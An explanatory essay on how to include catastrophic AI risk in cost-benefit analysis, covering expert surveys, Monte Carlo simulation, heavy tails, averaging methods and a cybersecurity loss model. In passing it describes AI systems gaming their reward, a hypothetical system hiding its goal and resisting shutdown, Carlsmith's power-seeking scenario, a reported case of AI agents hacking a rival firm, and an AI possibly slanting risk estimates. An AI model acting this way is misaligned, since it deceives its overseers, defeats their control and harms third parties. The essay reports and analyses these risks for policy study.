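# Catastrophic AI risk in cost-benefit analysis: simulation, heavy tails and ways to treat them

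## The cost-benefit calculation and its catastrophic term

Cost-benefit analysis is a way to judge whether a policy is worth what it costs. The analyst puts a money value on each change the policy would bring, then subtracts the costs from the benefits. Governments use the method for road safety, pollution limits and much other regulation, where most of the numbers come from past accidents and illnesses. For policy on artificial intelligence (AI), the analyst must also include catastrophe, which past data do not cover. "Catastrophe" here means an AI-caused disaster that kills millions of people or, in the extreme case, everyone.

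In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner made an early case for applying cost-benefit analysis to dangers such as asteroid impacts and runaway global warming. Shulman and Thornley cite the book as a precedent in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which covers nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They argue that governments should spend much more on prevention, even counting only the benefits to people alive today. They leave out the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing, partly because many voters are not concerned about them and partly because counting them would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk.

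Nobody knows whether a catastrophe will happen, so the calculation works with expected value, i.e. the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected value of minus $10. For a policy that makes a catastrophe less likely, the calculation fits on one line:

net benefit = (reduction in probability × loss avoided) − cost

For example, a measure that costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 1.0% to 0.6% would reduce the expected loss by $4 billion, for a net benefit of $2 billion.

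An analyst can enter either a point estimate or a probability distribution for each quantity in the formula. A point estimate is a single number, which may be a mean, a median or a best guess. A probability distribution gives the values that the quantity might take and the likelihood of each. If two analysts both think a risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, one could enter the median, 1%, as a point estimate and the other could enter the mean, 3.7%.

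The calculation discounts future gains and losses, counting them for less than the same amounts today. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a factor of 0.99 a year, which turns a loss of $100 ten years away into about $90 today. A factor of 0.97 would make it $74. For a loss fifty years away, the two factors give $61 and $22, so the choice of factor matters much more for a disaster late in the century than for one in 2030.

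### The price of a risk of death

Lives make up most of the loss in a catastrophe, and economists value them using the trade-offs people make between money and small risks of death. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would save one life on average. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the money a person would give up for a small cut in mortality risk, divided by the size of the cut ($1,000 ÷ 0.0001). Economists estimate it largely from the extra wages that workers earn in dangerous jobs. Jones notes that US agencies routinely use figures of $10 million or more.

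Jones then does the basic calculation for AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. US output (GDP) per head is about $85,000, so on this reckoning the average American would give up more than a year's output to eliminate the risk. But GDP is a yearly flow, while the $100,000 values all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests, the equivalent annual spending might be 5–10% of income. This range doesn't account for how effectively the money reduces the risk, which Jones then includes in a model of optimal spending.

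The multiplication does extrapolate beyond the evidence, because VSL estimates come from people's choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000. To avoid a risk a hundred times larger, people would probably pay less than a hundred times as much, because their means are limited.

No policy on offer removes the whole risk. By the same arithmetic, a policy that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would be worth $10,000 per person. A policy that cost $100 per person would break even if it lowered each person's risk by 0.001 percentage points. Such low break-even points help explain why Shulman and Thornley can say that their risk estimates need not be accurate, and that it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value.

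### Which catastrophes enter the sum

The economic literature on AI focuses mainly on two routes to mass death, one of which is misuse. Jones imagines a data centre full of AI experts in biochemistry, available to people who want a virus ten times deadlier and more virulent than smallpox. Engineered pathogens are the standard example because they spread after release without further effort by the attacker.

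The other route is loss of control over the AI systems themselves. Developers train a system by scoring its outputs with a rule called a reward function and using an algorithm to adjust the system towards higher scores. The score seldom captures everything the developers want. Shulman and Thornley cite a program that paused the game Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another that learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. When researchers moved the coin, the second program could still navigate the level but kept heading right. Such errors do little harm while people can switch the system off. A far more capable system with a wrong goal would have reason to perform well in training, hide the goal, and prevent its own shutdown, because shutdown would leave the goal unmet. The argument depends on abilities that Shulman and Thornley attribute to future systems, and they call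 their AI estimates the most speculative of the three they use.

The two routes overlap, so adding their probabilities can count the same disaster twice. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put the deliberate use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks in one category and "dangerous capabilities", which could cause harm through misuse, misaligned goals or accident, in another. They acknowledge that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

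Researchers disagree about which route is more dangerous. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports on a poll of 103 AI researchers by the technology news site Cybernews in October 2026. In it, 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, 28.2% chose structural effects such as economic upheaval and the concentration of power, and fewer chose systems that pursue goals contrary to human intentions. Structural harms can be grave, but they count toward the catastrophic term only if they kill people on a very large scale.

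An analyst can calculate a death rate for car accidents by dividing deaths by drivers, but there is no similar data for the worst AI outcomes. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and none has ever occurred. No record of human extinction could exist, because nobody would be left to keep one. Small failures of control have now been recorded. For example, the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into a rival company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. But analysts can't calculate the rate of events millions of times worse by counting break-ins.

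Analysts therefore estimate the probability from near-misses, statistical models, trends and judgement. Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Treating these as independent, they get 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is 1.85% a decade. They multiply by 5/9, because the event would kill at least 5 billion of a population below 9 billion, which gives an average American roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade. The same steps for AI alone give about 0.6%. These results depend on Ord's inputs, and his 10% for AI is the product of two judgements, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives.

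### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The largest survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has run it four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account in Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues, about 10% replied, and the group analysed 1,580 responses. The general question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (wording from the previous round, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Portfolio reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, compared with 5% and 16.2% in the previous round, which Grace and colleagues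 published in 2024.

The researchers' answers vary widely, which a middle value hides. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles for what is evidently the same December 2024 survey. A quarter of researchers answered 1% or less, and another quarter answered 25% or more, with some answers as high as 100%.

These percentages cannot go straight into the formula. The question set no date, so they are not risks per year or per decade. Disempowerment is also not death, so the VSL does not value it. The answers also depend on who is sampled. AI Impacts thinks its survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. Before a Harvard event on AI risk began, its audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a nearly identical question, which shows how much selection can change the result.

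Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk for the period from late 2025 to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds in which participants saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to institutions. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of reaching that level if organisations and governments added no further safeguards. Saeri and colleagues warn that the panel consists of risk specialists without a forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their peers. They also warn against combining the 18 figures into one, because the outcomes are probably correlated.

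Estimates are much lower when the threshold for catastrophe is much higher. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) about an AI-caused disaster that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports separate answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

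In a smaller poll by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, 50 Nordic researchers and experts disagreed widely about the risk of an AI catastrophe. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors gave the highest figures, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to give any estimate.

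| Source | Who answered | Outcome and period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment; no date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities; by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, May–June 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years; slow AI progress | Median 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
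| Forecasting Research Institute | The same experts | The same outcome; rapid AI progress | Median 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
| Cybernews, in Alliancy | 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | A catastrophe caused by AI; this century | Over four in ten say at least 10% |
| Svenska Dagbladet, in Omni | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or comparable permanent loss of control; before 2050 | From "low" to 60–80% |

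Individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known figures' estimates of the probability of doom, which run from below 0.01%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The highest is about ten thousand times the lowest, though the people listed do not all define doom the same way. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and deep learning pioneer, thought 10% was not unreasonable but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

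### Two difficulties

Uncertainty on this scale carries over fully to the monetary value of the risk. If a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, each person's risk of death is a tenth of the probability of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute's median for 2030 under slow progress then implies a risk of 0.008%, which at a VSL of $10 million is worth $800 per person. The same panel's median for 2100 under rapid progress implies a risk of 1%, worth the familiar $100,000 before discounting and counting only the minimum number of deaths.

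Discussion has so far done little to narrow such gaps. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier exercise that brought together sceptics and people concerned about AI. The two groups began roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance of existential catastrophe, and neither moved much towards the other. The participants identified questions whose answers might change their minds, but one of the best short-term questions was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

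The formula also requires an estimate of how much a policy would reduce the probability, and there is even less evidence for that. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to answer again, assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards, and the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. The difference is a poor estimate of the benefit of regulation, because the experts had no description of the safeguards, may have pictured quite different ones, and gave no opinion on which would work or what they would cost.

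The other difficulty is that the size of the loss varies so widely. At $10 million a life, 1 million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion. The scale Saeri and colleagues used puts that in the same catastrophic category as a loss of $100 billion, which is a hundred times smaller, and the category extends to the death of everyone. An average over so wide a range depends heavily on the largest losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Valued at $100 billion, that event adds $62 billion to the expected loss. The same panel's median probability for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050, under slow progress, was 1%. With 800 million deaths, and a VSL of only $1 million to allow for lower incomes outside the United States, that event adds $8 trillion, or about 99% of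 the total for the two.

Even if the panel's probability for the larger event were ten times too high, that event would still contribute $800 billion to the expected loss, about thirteen times as much as the smaller one. The result therefore depends most on the probability with the least evidence behind it. If the probability of ever larger losses falls slowly enough, as it does in some distributions with a power-law tail, the expected loss may not be finite.

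## When a distribution gives a different answer from a point estimate

Analysts who use distributions instead of point estimates usually compute the result by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer randomly draws a value for each uncertain input from that input's distribution, runs the model, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The records show how often each result comes up, and their average approximates the expected value. The method accounts for uncertainty about the right values of a model's inputs (parameter uncertainty) but not about the right form of the model (structural uncertainty).

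Replacing point estimates with distributions often leaves the expected value unchanged. In the earlier example, a measure costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.4 percentage points, for an expected benefit of $4 billion. Suppose instead that the reduction is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6 points, and the loss equally likely to be $0.5 trillion or $1.5 trillion. If the two inputs are independent, the four possible combinations are equally likely. They give benefits of $1 billion, $3 billion, $3 billion and $9 billion, which still average $4 billion.

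The rule behind this is that, for independent X and Y,

mean of (X × Y) = (mean of X) × (mean of Y)

and it extends to any number of inputs. If a model only multiplies independent inputs, and each point estimate is a mean, a simulation will reproduce the product of the means, give or take some sampling error. It does add the spread, since in one of the four cases above the measure costs more than it saves. But an analyst who goes by expected value would make the same decision with or without it.

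### Where the shortcut breaks down

Best guesses are often medians, and in a lopsided distribution the median can lie far below the mean. Suppose an analyst thinks a risk of catastrophe is as likely to be above 1% as below it, and is 90% confident that it lies between 0.1% and 10%. A lognormal distribution fits this description. In such a distribution the logarithm of the risk follows the familiar bell curve, where 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. The standard deviation σ of the logarithm is therefore ln(10) ÷ 1.645, or 1.40, and the mean is

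mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2) = 1% × exp(0.98) ≈ 2.7%

The mean is higher than the median because high draws raise it more than low draws reduce it. A risk of 10% is nine percentage points above the median, while a risk of 0.1% is only 0.9 points below it. The highest 5% of draws account for about 40% of the mean. (The distribution also gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance to impossible risks above 100%, but counting those as 100% only lowers the mean to 2.6%.) An analyst who entered the median of 1% in the benefit formula would understate the expected loss by a factor of almost three. The error compounds if a model multiplies inputs with this much spread. With three independent inputs, the mean result is about 19 times the product of their medians.

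Means can mislead too, if the inputs move together. The full version of the rule has an extra term:

mean of (X × Y) = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive when X and Y tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. In the example of the $2 billion measure, suppose the larger reduction always goes with the larger loss. The benefit is then $1 billion or $9 billion, and the average rises to $5 billion. If the larger reduction always goes with the smaller loss, the benefit is $3 billion either way. The second pattern is a worry for AI policy because very capable systems could do more damage and also be harder for any safety measure to restrain. An analyst who treated the inputs as independent would then overstate the benefit.

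The remaining source of error is curved relationships. By Jensen's inequality, if a function is convex (its graph bends upwards), the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average input. If it is concave (bending downwards), the average is no higher. The present value of a distant loss is a convex function of the annual discount factor. An analyst who can't decide between factors of 0.99 and 0.97 might settle on 0.98, which makes a loss of $100 in fifty years worth $36 today. But the two original factors give $61 and $22, which average $41. The gap is wider for a loss in a hundred years, at $13 against $21.

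Cumulative risk is a concave function of yearly risk, so calculating it from the mean yearly risk gives too high an answer. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be zero or 2%. Over fifty years the total risk is either zero or 64%, which averages to 32%. Using the mean yearly risk of 1% gives 39%. In general, replacing a point estimate with a distribution can raise or lower the answer, depending on whether the model is convex or concave in the uncertain input.

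### The empty galaxy

A well-known case of a distribution overturning a point estimate comes from astronomy. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, in a galaxy with so many stars, nobody had seen any sign of other civilisations. Astronomers often approach the question with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fractions of planets that develop life and then intelligence, and how long a civilisation stays detectable. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the puzzle arises because people put a single number on each factor, which claims a certainty that nobody has.

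They illustrate this with a simplified case in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at any one star. With a point estimate of 0.1 for each factor, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then contain 100 civilisations on average, and the probability that it contains none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Suppose instead that each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Each factor still has a mean of 0.1, and because the factors are independent, the expected number of civilisations is still 100. But when Sandberg and colleagues ran the simulation, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time. A few low factors are enough to make the product tiny. If the product is 1 in 200 billion, the expected number of civilisations is 0.5, and the chance that the galaxy has none is about 60%. The expected number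 is below about nine in half of all draws. The mean stays at 100 because a few draws give thousands, up to a maximum of about 51,000.

Jensen's inequality explains why the chance of an empty galaxy changed so much while the expected number of civilisations did not. The expected number, N, is the product of the factors. The chance of an empty galaxy is roughly exp(−N), which is steeply convex, so averaging it over many possible values of N gives a far higher result than calculating it once at N = 100.

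Sandberg and colleagues then applied the idea to the real equation. Published estimates of the number of civilisations ran from 0.0003 to 100 million. They picked a published value at random for each factor, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times. These "synthetic" estimates had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, yet 30% were below one. They also built distributions from their own reading of the science, which gave about a 52% chance that no other detectable civilisation exists in the galaxy.

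Lumina, a company that sells modelling software, rebuilt that second model and got 48%. Its version also shows that median inputs can be very misleading. Using the median of each factor gives 2,000 civilisations, while the mean of the simulation is 27.8 million. Lumina considers the range for the origin of life implausibly wide, but narrower assumptions still left a 17% to 23% chance of an empty galaxy. A critic who allowed for habitable moons, and who took life's early start on Earth as a sign that life begins easily, got 6%. The result therefore depends heavily on the ranges, but even 6% is far higher than 10⁻⁴⁴.

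### Carlsmith's six steps

Arguments about AI catastrophe can have the same multiplied form. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divides the route to disaster into six steps. The systems in question outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. All the steps have to happen by 2070:

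1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power against their designers' wishes than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
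6. This outcome is an existential catastrophe, i.e. it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so the probabilities can be multiplied even though the steps are related. The product of the first four is 13.5%, and the last two lower it to about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

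Carlsmith warns that the numbers are rough and that splitting the forecast into steps can bias them. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they may set the later probabilities too low. They may also hesitate to give any step a very high probability, in which case each extra step lowers the product. Disaster could also happen without one of the steps, which makes the product a lower bound. Carlsmith adds that a forecast with fewer steps has the opposite weakness, because it can hide how many things must go wrong.

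### Bates's simulation

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates applied the astronomers' method to these steps. He wrote the essay for a competition held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. Both sets of probabilities are several years old and are now useful as illustrations of the method.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions assumed that human-level AI had been invented, and an added step required that nobody deliberately give the system a catastrophic task. Bates reports average answers of 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall risk, respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

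For the simulation, Bates drew one random answer to each of the six questions, usually from six different people, and multiplied them. Across 5,000 runs, just over half of the results were below 3%, while around 5% were at 50% or higher. The headline figure was 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7%. According to Bates, this is because high and low draws don't cancel out. Six draws of 60% give about 5%, but replacing one with 10% and another with 100% gives 1.3%.

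That explains why so many runs end up near zero, but it can't explain the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. Because the draws were independent, the arithmetic mean of the simulated risks should equal the product of the arithmetic means of the six sets of answers, and it very nearly does, at 9.65% compared with 9.74%.

The figure of 18.7% is higher because Bates calculated the published averages as geometric means of the odds, not as arithmetic means. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 and 99% is odds of 99. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. For odds of 1 and 99 it is about 10, which converts back to a probability of 91%, whereas the arithmetic mean of 50% and 99% is 74.5%.

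Averaging odds in this way gives extra weight to answers close to 0% or 100%. Most respondents gave high probabilities for the individual steps, so the method raised those averages and their product. Most of the simulated totals were close to zero, so the same method lowered the final figure to 1.6%. The simulation had almost no effect on the mean. The falls from 18.7% to 9.7% and from 9.65% to 1.6% come from how Bates averaged the answers and the simulated totals, respectively.

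Mixing answers from different people lowered the mean. If one respondent answers 10% to all six questions and another answers 99%, multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If the simulation instead draws each answer from either person at random, the mean falls to 2.6%, because nearly every run includes at least one of the low answers. The effect was smaller in the real survey, where the arithmetic mean is about 17.3% when each respondent's answers are kept together. People who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to others, and the random mixing removed that link.

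| Calculation from the same survey | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Respondents' direct answers, averaged | 23.2% |
| Product of the six averages (geometric means of odds) | 18.7% |
| Each respondent's own product, arithmetic mean | about 17.3% |
| Product of the six arithmetic means | 9.74% |
| 5,000 mixed runs, arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Each respondent's own product, geometric mean of odds | about 2.3% |
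| 5,000 mixed runs, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Whether to keep each respondent's answers together depends on why respondents differ. If they disagree because they hold different overall views of AI, one of which may be right, each respondent's answers belong together. If the differences are mostly separate errors on separate questions, mixing answers from different respondents does less harm. Bates acknowledges that the method fails when inputs are correlated.

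The headline figure also depends on a small number of low answers. It rose from 1.6% to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

### Which average to bet on

The benefit of a policy is six times larger if the formula uses 9.65% instead of 1.6%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrates the choice with two experts who put the probability of an event at 1% and 10%, and a listener who can't tell which to trust. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%.

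Forecasters have good reasons to use the geometric method for pooling opinions. It was slightly more accurate than averaging the probabilities on 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Also, if everyone agrees on how strongly a new piece of evidence counts, they get the same result whether they pool their forecasts before or after taking it into account. But part of the method's success may be because groups of forecasters have often been too cautious, which makes any method that pushes their average towards 0% or 100% look good.

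An analyst with several possible worlds in mind has a different task, which one reader illustrated with two coins in a reply to Bates. The first coin is fair. If it lands heads, the second coin has a 99% chance of heads, and if it lands tails, the second coin has a 1% chance of heads. Before either toss, the chance that the second coin lands heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities. The geometric mean is 9.9% for heads and also 9.9% for tails, so the two chances don't add up to 100%.

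Bates had averaged odds, however, and the geometric mean of the odds in this example is exactly 1, or 50%. The reader therefore offered a lopsided case. One coin is fair, and the other has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, with both equally likely. A bet wins $80 if both coins land heads and loses $20 otherwise. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so the arithmetic mean is 25%, and the bet is worth

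0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5

The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, at which the bet seems to lose $11 on average. Someone who relied on that figure would turn down a bet that makes $5 on average when a new coin is picked for each play.

The arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability. The overall chance of an event is the sum of its chances in each possible world, each multiplied by the probability of that world. Expected loss is calculated the same way, so if the size of the loss doesn't depend on which world is real, the formula should use the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

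Bates accepted the arithmetic mean for the coins but was not sure that the simulated risks were comparable, because they come from people's forecasts, and the geometric method has its own support for combining those. Bates had only a weak preference for the geometric method, and thought that looking at the whole distribution mattered more than choosing an average. The essay gives the example of trousers, which should not be made to fit the average number of legs per person, about 1.97.

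The reply is a fair defence of distributions, but it doesn't justify using the 1.6% in cost-benefit analysis. The track record of geometric pooling doesn't justify it either, because it doesn't show whether to pool people's answers before or after multiplying them. Pooling first gives 18.7%, and pooling afterwards gives 2.3%.

The comparison with the Drake equation is also weaker than it looks. The astronomers wanted the probability that there are no alien civilisations, which depends on the whole distribution of their possible number. Bates quotes an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and creates either 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that there are none. In the AI case, the uncertain quantity is itself a probability, and only its mean enters the expected loss. If a coin toss decides whether the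 risk of an AI catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the chance of catastrophe is the mean, 18%.

### When the spread matters to a decision

Bates's advice to look past the mean does apply when a policy works better in some worlds than in others. Suppose two analysts both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. The first thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The second thinks there is a 90% chance that it is only 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 99.1%. A measure that halves the risk in every world would lower the expected risk by five percentage points for both. A measure that halves the risk where it is below 50% and does nothing where it is higher would still lower it by five points for the first analyst, but by less than a twentieth of a point for the second. The fraction of the risk that this measure removes depends on how high the risk is, so the mean risk no longer determines the measure's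 value.

Some policies change which world comes about. If a rule halved the second analyst's 10% chance of ending up in the very dangerous world, the overall risk would fall by almost five percentage points. An analyst therefore has to know whether the distribution describes something policy can change, and a survey may not reveal this. Suppose three quarters of experts are nearly certain that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, and the rest are nearly certain that they aren't. They could be disagreeing about a technical fact that no policy can alter. They could also be disagreeing about who will build the systems, if the task is hard for a careless developer but manageable for one with a strong safety team. In that case, rules about who may build them could reduce the risk substantially.

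The spread also matters when there is time to learn before acting. Bates recommends that funders prepare separate strategies for a low-risk and a high-risk world, and spend much more on finding out which one they are in. In the simulation, one of the most informative questions was whether people could contain a system that was trying to take power. The self-described experts also differed most from the rest on this step, putting the chance that containment would fail at 75.9%, against 57.0% for the whole group.

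The $2 billion measure from the start of this section shows how much such knowledge can be worth. Its four possible benefits are $1 billion, $3 billion, $3 billion and $9 billion, so a government that adopts it without knowing more gains $2 billion on average after costs. If the government could first find out which case applied, it would drop the measure in the $1 billion case and avoid a net loss of $1 billion. Its average gain would rise to $2.25 billion, so it should be willing to pay up to $250 million for the answer. Economists call this amount the value of information.

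## Building a Monte Carlo model of AI losses

A realistic loss model can have dozens of uncertain inputs, and the analyst has to supply a distribution for each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed attempts for AI, estimates how much more damage cyberattackers would do each year with help from AI. The losses fall well short of catastrophe, and the estimates leave out deaths. But there are more records of cybercrime than of most other dangers from AI, so an analyst of rarer disasters would have to take the same steps with less data.

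### From attackers to dollars

Building the model starts with dividing the route to harm into stages. Murray and colleagues sorted attacks by attacker, target and type, then dropped combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others, or unlikely to change with AI. This left nine scenarios: email fraud by amateurs, data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that knock services offline, ransomware (which locks a victim's data until they pay) against small firms, ransomware against large firms, sabotage of small infrastructure sites, sabotage of large infrastructure sites, and espionage by the most capable states.

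Each scenario has its own model, which multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 groups each make 40 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 75, the success rate to 8% and the damage to $250,000, the expected loss triples to $60 million.

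An attack succeeds only if every necessary step works, so its chance of success is itself a product of the steps' probabilities. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps worked, as in Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. An attack with five steps that each work 80% of the time succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each step to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time, so a small improvement at every step nearly doubles the expected losses.

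### Asking experts for distributions

To model attacks without AI help, Murray and colleagues took their numbers from past attacks, mostly from before criminals used AI widely, and had an expert review each model. The records of these attacks are incomplete because attackers rarely report their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

There are no records of what future AI systems will add to the risk, so the experts had to use their judgement. They imagined an AI system that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty, then estimated each factor for attackers with full access to it. The problems came from Cybench (40 security puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). If their estimates are right, an analyst can update the risk estimate whenever a new AI system scores higher, without asking the experts again.

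The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For every factor and difficulty level, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. The scenario of ransomware against small firms alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. To save work, the team did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. Any effect this missed must be small, because AI could multiply the success rate of such a step by at most 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18.

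The next task is to turn four numbers into a distribution. People who give a best guess tend to give the mode, i.e. the single most likely value, which in a lopsided distribution can be far from the mean. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues used a PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a mode m and a maximum b, and whose mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

If the damage from an attack is most likely $100,000 but could be anywhere from $50,000 to $1 million, the mean is about $242,000. A drawback for work on catastrophes is that the distribution gives no probability to losses above b, so whoever sets b also sets the largest loss the model can simulate.

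The experts were not equally good at judging their own uncertainty. Someone far from the group's average should usually give a wider range, unless they know something the others don't. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI starting value, apparently without taking that value into account.

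Human experts covered only the one ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five different specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups covered, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when estimates are multiplied, so if three factors are each 70% too low, their product is less than 3% of what it should be. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was much higher than the AI's, in places by more than a factor of ten, so the results for the other eight scenarios may well be too low.

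*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, adds the objection that an AI system estimating the danger from AI is itself the kind of system being assessed. A sufficiently capable system might recognise the purpose of the exercise and slant its answers. Better accuracy on past questions would not fully answer this objection.

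### Inputs that move together

A better AI system would probably help attackers at several stages at once. Murray and colleagues capture part of this by tying the factors to the same test scores, so a more capable system changes them together. In each run, they also draw all the factors from a single expert. This keeps an expert's high or low answers together, unlike the random mixing in Bates's simulation.

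Dependence between the factors increases the spread of losses as well as the mean. Suppose each of the four factors has a lognormal distribution with σ = 0.5, so that 90% of its values lie between 0.44 and 2.3 times its median. If the factors are independent, the loss has a σ of 1.0, its mean is 1.6 times its median, and one draw in twenty is more than 5 times the median. If the factors are perfectly correlated, σ is 2.0, the mean is 7.4 times the median, and one draw in twenty is more than 27 times the median. An analyst who gets every distribution right but wrongly assumes independence could therefore understate the expected loss by a factor of 4.5.

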